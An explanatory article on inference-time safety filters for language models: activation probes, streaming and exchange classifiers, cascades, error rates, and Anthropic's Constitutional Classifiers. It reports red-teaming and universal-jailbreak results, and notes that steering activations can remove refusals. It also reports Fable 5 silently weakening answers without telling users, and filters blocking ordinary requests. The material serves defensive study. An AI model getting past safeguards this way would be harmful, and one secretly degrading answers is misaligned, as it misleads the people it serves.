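# Inference-time safety filters: stopping a language model in mid-answer and suppressing features it does not need

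## How a language model can be watched and edited while it writes

An inference-time safety filter acts on a language model while the model is running. ("Inference" means using a model, as opposed to training it.) The filter reads the model's text, or the numbers the model computes while producing that text, and either ends the answer early or removes part of the computation. It does not change the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Safety training does change them, so that the model refuses harmful requests on its own.

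Developers add filters to stop harmful answers that a model still gives after refusal training. Some users get these answers through jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the newer Astra refused 91.5%.

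### One token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. Each step is one pass through the model, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes, and a filter can intervene between any two of them.

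*FreoStream* (2026), a paper on filters of this kind, defines the step formally. At step $t$ the filter receives the user's request $x$, the tokens already written $y_{<t}$ and the newest token $y_t$. It returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block), and the first "unsafe" judgement ends the answer. This limits the filter because the model may not yet have written the tokens that would settle whether a sentence is harmful.

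Each pass runs through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adjusts that vector based on the preceding tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. A conversation of $S$ tokens gave them a table with $S$ rows and several thousand columns.

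The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so a small classifier that reads them (a probe) adds almost no computation. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues built picked out high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also gives this reuse of the model's existing computation as the reason for using probes.

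### Features as directions

A single entry in an activation rarely means anything. Researchers work from the assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a property of the text (a feature) as a direction in the space of possible activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of input about cats, which tends to yield activations that lie far along a "furriness" direction and far along another for pointy ears. Some of the evidence predates chatbots, including an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats. The vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", so the difference in gender is roughly the same vector in both pairs.

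*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to find the direction for harmful requests. Researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activation of each prompt's last token at one layer. They then subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Alternatively, they use logistic regression, which fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Both methods produce a vector $w$ with as many entries as an activation $h$. The score of a new activation is $w \cdot h$, the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, if activations have two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 5, while (4, −3), a vector of the same length, scores 0.

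The same vector can also be used to edit the model's activations. Pushing them along the harm direction can make the model refuse harmless prompts, and pushing them the opposite way can make it answer harmful ones. This shows that the direction helps cause refusals and isn't just correlated with them. A careless edit can therefore remove a safeguard.

A direction learned in one setting often fails in another, and Karlekar and colleagues give two possible reasons. The training prompts may contain an accidental marker of harm, and the direction may track that marker instead of the concept. Or the model may encode the concept differently in different settings, so no single direction works in all of them. In their work on harmful requests, the two settings are blunt prompts and prompts written to get past a refusal. A safety filter has to work on both. There is also some doubt about the linear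 representation hypothesis itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. A weak version is enough for a probe, which needs only a direction that separates the cases it will meet.

### Where a filter can sit

The earliest place to filter is the prompt, before the model has written anything, but a filter there has only the request to go on. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first used a classifier to pick out risky prompts and protected the model only on those. The classifier marked 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all the successful attacks. They then dropped the classifier and protected every request.

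A filter can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a model's reasoning may contain signs that it is about to comply with a harmful request before those signs reach the answer. OpenAI's classifiers for Astra check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop it automatically.

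The third place for a filter is the model's activations. Timm and colleagues consider such a filter often harder to bypass than one that reads only text, because it draws on the computation that produces the answer. However, each probe fits only one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the activation patterns differ, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

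Moderation usually waits until the answer is complete, by which time the user may have read it. A streaming filter scores the answer as it appears, but it has to act at the right time. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on one such filter, describes how acting on the first few words may cut off a legitimate chemistry lesson, while waiting for certainty may let dangerous instructions through. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence as a compromise, because a single token carries too little meaning and a whole answer comes too late. The system holds each sentence in a buffer and releases it only if it passes the check.

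Filters in different places catch different harmful cases. In OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.6 safeguards on biology, monitoring caught 87.7% of the harmful cases at the prompt and 89.7% at the generation stage, and the whole system caught 94.8%. For cybersecurity the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so the whole system caught only slightly more than monitoring at the generation stage. OpenAI built these test sets to be hard, and the results don't count the harmless conversations that the system interrupts.

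### Halting and suppressing

A filter can halt an answer when it detects possibly harmful content. On GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of the three models in that family, activation classifiers first pause the stream of text to the user. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and either blocks the rest or lets the stream resume. The user sees either a cut-off answer or a short delay.

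Suppression changes what the model computes while letting it continue writing. The simplest version subtracts the part of each activation along an unwanted direction. A stricter version keeps only the directions that a task needs. Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and switch features off in that representation.

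Mistakes are easier to notice when a filter stops an answer than when it suppresses a feature. A user whose harmless answer is halted can see that it happened, and can complain or try again. If suppression removes something the model needed, the answer may still read well but be slightly worse, with nothing to signal the error. Suppression can also run on every token without a decision about whether to act. When it does, there are no false alarms to count, and the equivalent measure is how much worse the model gets at its intended tasks.

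### A list of harms, or a record of what is normal

Someone also has to define "unwanted". OpenAI starts from a list of threats. In the GPT-5.6 safeguards, a fast classifier detects whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. A slower model then places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. A list lets designers collect examples, train on them and debate what to block, but harms missing from the list get through.

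The alternative is to define what is normal or necessary and treat everything else as suspect. Anomaly detection records normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Scoping limits a general model to the tasks it is deployed for. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant has no use for virology, so the bank loses nothing if the model can't discuss it. Neither approach requires examples of each harm. But most new behaviour is harmless, and a customer's odd question departs from the record just as an attack does. The choice between this alternative and listing known harms depends partly on whether an operator would rather miss some harmful behaviour or restrict some harmless behaviour.

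### Costs and error rates

Anyone evaluating a filter needs to consider the computation it uses, the delay and loss of usefulness it causes, how often it errs, and how well it works against people who adapt to it. The strongest defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested raised refusals of safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on one model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on another. Those prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

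Most filters output a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the filter acts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Papers often give the share of harmful cases caught instead, called recall or the true positive rate. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

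Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare filters without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, for every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for a filter that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect filter.

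A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor filter. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. Yet with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. The probe catches far more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be intolerable if every flag ended a conversation, but they are acceptable in a cascade, where a filter that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more.

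A false positive rate of 1% is still high when harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a much better filter that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 95 harmful conversations. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its alarms will be correct.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, the precision, is

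$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that are harmful, TPR the share of those that the filter catches and FPR the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Suppose the filter in the example caught all 100 harmful conversations: one alarm in eleven would be right, hardly an improvement. Cut the false positive rate to 0.01% instead, and nearly half of the alarms are right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through a similar case, in which violations make up 0.1% of content and a false positive rate of 0.1% already makes about half of all detections false.

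Forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy. To guard against it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, reports precision at a fixed, low rate of harm. Many evaluations don't do this. If half of the million conversations were harmful, the filter above would be right in 99.9% of its alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of filters for AI agents. They found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076 when attacks were 2% of cases, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the harmless cases looked suspicious.

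Harmful and harmless answers on a dangerous subject share most of their vocabulary, so the people a filter interrupts by mistake are likely to be those with a professional reason to ask. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set can mislead even when nobody is trying to beat the filter. *HaloGuard 2.0* observes that in most collections of model answers, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a filter can score well by judging only the prompt. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one benchmark and tested them on a second, where none did better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). One of the same designs reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second benchmark.

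People who want to get past a filter make this worse by trying again. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the effect by running 300 harmful requests against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first used fixed prompts, then used a second language model as the attacker, with up to ten attempts at each request. Two of the defences in the table alter the prompt. The layered defence combines those two and also has the model re-read its own answer in a fresh context.

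| Defence | Success with fixed prompts | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |

Most of the rise came from repeated attempts rather than clever ones. The success rate of the attacker's first attempt was within 7 percentage points of that of the fixed prompts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still got past the layered defence on 41. If every attempt on every request had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on about 64% of requests. The measured 45% is lower, presumably because some requests fail however often the attacker repeats them. A fixed test can also rank defences wrongly. On one of the two models in the study, two defences changed places once the attacker could retry.

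*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defences with low attack success on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The true gap is probably smaller, because the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases chosen as vulnerable and the fixed one from 420. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats the pattern as established and reports only results from adversaries who know which defence they face, except for one defence that its budget couldn't cover. Testing against adaptive attackers is still unusual, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included them.

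GPT-5.6 Sol has been through both kinds of test. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, working with the research organisation FAR.AI, ran 1,500 prepared jailbreaks against four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Random combinations alone produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither random nor expert-guided combinations produced any against GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers deliberately excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses, and they state that passing the test does not guarantee security.

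The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did adjust, and it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including a view of the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI was also patching the safeguards between rounds, so the two teams did not face exactly the same system. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and close the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

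## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a probe and a classifier that stop an answer

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters it built to stop the models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It described the first generation in January 2025 and the second in January 2026, in enough detail to compare the computation they need and the errors they make. The 2025 system used two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation as text. The 2026 system puts a probe in front of a single external classifier and needs far less computation.

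### The 2025 system

The name comes from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such rules to generate artificial training conversations, and added a lot of harmless text to reduce false positives. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting for real ones.

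Anthropic trained one classifier to judge the prompt and another to judge the answer as it streamed to the user. The output classifier could halt an answer partway through. The input classifier also caught prompts meant to get around the output classifier.

Anthropic reports that the two classifiers together cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Outsiders whom the company invited to break the system in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

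In later tests, Anthropic found that judging an answer without its prompt also left gaps. Attackers who used them got worse answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. They still considered the gaps serious, because the loss varied so much between attacks that somebody could probably find one that reduced accuracy less.

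### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. "Heat the mixture gently for ten minutes" is harmless in a custard recipe but may be harmful in other instructions. The exchange classifier can distinguish these cases, at least when the prompt shows what the answer refers to, while a classifier that processes only the answer can't.

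Anthropic red-teamed each design by paying people to attack it. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. A language model graded the answers against a checklist for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

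Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

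The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. It used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the answers, whereas the older pair had used a smaller model.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second, whose classification was final. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

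If running the larger classifier once takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 1/3 of a unit for the first stage and 1/10 for the second, or 0.43 in total. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total even though it uses the smaller model, so any further saving had to come mainly from there.

In total, the cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Splitting the work accounted for only part of this reduction. The researchers had also moved to newer base models and more efficient software, and they report that the updated second-stage classifier alone cut computation threefold.

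Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as for the single-exchange classifier. No bounty entry got answers to all eight questions in the required detail. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How the probe scores a token

The 2026 system replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. At each token $t$, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the guarded model and joins them into one long vector $\psi_t$. It then computes

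$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

where $W$ holds one weight for each entry of the vector and $b$ is a constant. The score $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 3 to 95% and a logit of −3 to 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe, which reads every layer, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

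A single token can get a high score by accident, and in a filter that halts on one flag, one accident ends the answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Shorter and longer windows both let more attacks through. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average takes the place of the window. In its usual form this is

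$$s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) z_t$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old scores fade. The software then has to store only one number for each conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### Why a harmless opening should cost nothing

The training labels cause a harder problem, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to judge unfinished ones. For example, two answers might open with the same paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. That answer is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". If every token counts equally in training, the two labels pull the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful.

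Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the tokens. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y$ is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The cross-entropy loss $\ell$ is $-\ln p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to harm. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more weight high-scoring tokens get. A very large $\tau$ would make all tokens count equally, and the researchers used $\tau = 1$.

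With that setting, a token with a smoothed logit of −3 gets about one four-hundredth of the weight of a token with a logit of 3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, and the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens also get the most weight, so the loss penalizes confident false alarms heavily. This suits a filter that stops an answer after a single flag.

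The weights always add up to 1, so the probe can't avoid a high loss on a harmful answer by scoring every token as harmless. If it does, the tokens with the least negative scores get most of the weight, and training raises those scores. On the fixed set of attacks, a probe trained without smoothing or weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best.

### Scoring a short answer

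An invented eight-token answer shows how the parts work together. The third token is a word that sounds alarming but is harmless in context, and the answer becomes harmful at the sixth. To keep the numbers small, the window is three tokens instead of 16, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Token | Raw logit | Average of last three | Share of training weight | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | – | – | −3.00 |
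| 2 | −4 | – | – | −3.50 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 1.6% | 0.25 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 1.6% | −1.38 |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | 1.6% | −2.69 |
| 6 | 1 | −2 | 0.6% | −0.84 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.5% | 1.08 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 90.0% | 3.04 |

In training, the last token gets 90% of the weight in the loss. If the label is "harmful", the loss is 0.15, compared with 1.13 under equal weights, because the probe's low scores early in the answer count for very little. If the label is "harmless", the loss is 2.79 instead of 0.80, because the probe wrongly gave a high score at the end.

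Suppose the probe escalates an exchange when the moving average passes 2. The raw logit passes 2 at the third token, which would be a false alarm, but the moving average is only 0.25 there. The average passes 2 at the eighth token, and the exchange goes to the external classifier. Because smoothing delays the escalation, the user has by then received two tokens of the harmful part, or three if the software releases each token before checking it.

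### Combining the two scores

The external classifier in the final system is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the purpose. It reads the escalated exchange and returns a logit of its own. The final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the example, if the classifier rates the exchange as harmless and returns −4, the final score is −0.13. If it returns 2, the final score is 2.57. With a halting threshold of 1, the answer continues in the first case and stops in the second.

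The probe's score stays in the formula because it adds information. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the external classifier agreed less on how to rank the attacks than two external classifiers did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while averaging two external classifiers helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to report the result, which usually makes a method look better than it is. This probably matters little here, because equal weights did almost as well.

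The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier on those attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it halt answers on its own. The researchers also cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the tests didn't cover very long prompts, which probes are known to handle poorly.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in "shadow" mode, in which a filter scores conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

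### What the probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to illustrate how much compute a linear probe needs. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each entry it reads, so reading $L$ layers of $d$ entries takes about $2Ld$ operations per token. They put $L$ at 46 and $d$ at 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. A small external classifier, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, needs about 8 billion.

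Those dimensions are wrong for Gemma 3 27B. The published model has 62 layers of 5,376 entries, so the probe would need about 667,000 operations per token. (The older Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, which may explain the mistake.) The correction increases the probe's computation by 77%, but the small classifier still needs 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, down from 21,000 times. The probe therefore still adds almost no computation. The count leaves out the engineering work needed to get activations out of the software that serves the model.

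The cascade of two external classifiers used 0.43 times the compute of a full second-stage reading per exchange. If the probe's compute is counted as zero, the new system uses 0.055 times that of a full reading, because it escalates 5.5% of traffic. That is 7.9 times less, and Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly eight times. Nearly all of the saving comes from removing the first external classifier and sending about half as much traffic to the second.

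### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare all four designs, with computation scaled so that the 2025 design is 100. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of vulnerabilities, calculated from their counts assuming that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate.

| Design | Relative compute | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
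|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The fall in cost is large and well supported. If the old system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, a system with 3.5% of that overhead would add about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1%.

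The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% it reported in 2025. Its later implementation of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refused more queries than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade, so saving computation may have left some users without an answer. All of these rates count every refused query, including any that should have been refused.

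The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts can't establish it. Its rate, the lowest in the column, is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts, which took the red-teamers an estimated 1,736 hours. The interval for that rate overlaps those of all three other designs. If the final system were exactly as weak as the 2025 design, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

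Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions between rounds, raised the top reward and began giving participants sample questions with their grading checklists. Some of these changes should have made the attackers more effective, which would count in the newer systems' favour in the comparison. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning an attack that works on all eight questions. Sharma and colleagues had required only a majority. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find and worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it would seem to qualify as universal under that earlier definition.

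### Fable 5: handing the request to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with classifiers for several subjects besides biology, including cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models. After a flag, the system can pass the request to a less capable Claude model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, to answer, instead of ending the conversation as the earlier filters did. If the flag was a false alarm, the user then gets a weaker answer rather than no answer.

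Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing, disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Researchers objected within hours. Someone who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model had weakened it. Within days of the release, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that such requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

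Some of the criticism was of the policy and would have applied even to a filter that made no mistakes. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the laboratory with the best model should itself stop using it for frontier AI work, without restricting anyone else's access. Other complaints were about errors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. The article describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

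Part of this strictness is deliberate. When it redeployed Fable 5 after a period offline, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
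- Low-risk uses, such as looking for weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates. Any block here is probably a false positive.

Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifier is therefore working as intended when it blocks a penetration tester who may have done nothing wrong. The same request can come from an attacker or from a professional with permission, so only a better way to check who is asking would help the tester.

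*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the filters also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. When some prompts are rerouted, the score measures a mixture of the two models, and when all of them are, it measures only the weaker one.

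Later models follow the same pattern. Anthropic's developer documentation lists classifiers on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A program that sends a flagged request receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and the name of the policy area, and the developer can have the request retried on another model. The Fable apps switch models automatically by default. According to Anthropic, users can turn this off, and a flag then pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message or choose another model.

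Telling users about each flag also helps attackers refine their next attempt. One countermeasure is to charge for attempts. In biology, AI development and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), Anthropic bills for requests that the filters block before any output. These categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. In other categories, requests blocked at that point are free, so users don't pay for the mistakes of less accurate filters. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signs that an account is trustworthy, to block fewer legitimate requests.

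### Tests after deployment

Anthropic gave red-teamers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute more help than bounty hunters get. They had direct access to classifier scores, along with details of the safeguards and their known weaknesses. Anthropic says this access helped them find vulnerabilities faster. Like the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, these tests show what a very well-informed attacker could do.

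Attackers can now automate much of the search as well. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters. The test used the same eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

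Anthropic ran this test itself, and the test compares one kind of attacker with another, so it does not measure the share of attacks that the classifiers stop. It does weaken any assurance based on hours of human effort, such as the 1,736 hours of red-teaming behind the 2026 paper, because an attacker with a comparable automated tool would need far fewer hours to break the system.

Even a strong filter has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which disclosed that the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem during development, when software bugs worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the whole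 system from end to end, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the system around it is misconfigured.

### Asking the model after it has answered

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method that reviews conversations after Claude answers and doesn't stop any answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, gives a priority score for human review, and explains the judgement in a sentence. The user doesn't see any of this.

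Self-assessment, like a probe, takes little extra computation because it reuses results the model has already computed. As it writes, a language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again, but Claude only needs to process the short instruction and write a few tokens. In production this adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

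On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed would not lower it.

Zhang and colleagues expect the method to improve with each new model, because the model that holds the conversation also judges it. Figures reported by 凤凰网 for four models of different sizes support this. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The method also caught harms missing from its training examples. When the researchers removed all examples of financial fraud, Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud cases in the test. An ordinary probe tends to recognise only the categories its designers labelled.

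However, self-assessment performed poorly as a live filter, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which messages triggered a block and keep changing them until one got through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers get no such signal, but the user has already read the harmful answer by the time anyone reviews it.

The 1% false positive rate, about 20 times the share of queries that the 2026 classifiers refuse, would also be too high for stopping answers. It is more acceptable when the flags only decide what people look at first. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to Anthropic's safety staff. In one case this uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National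 Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

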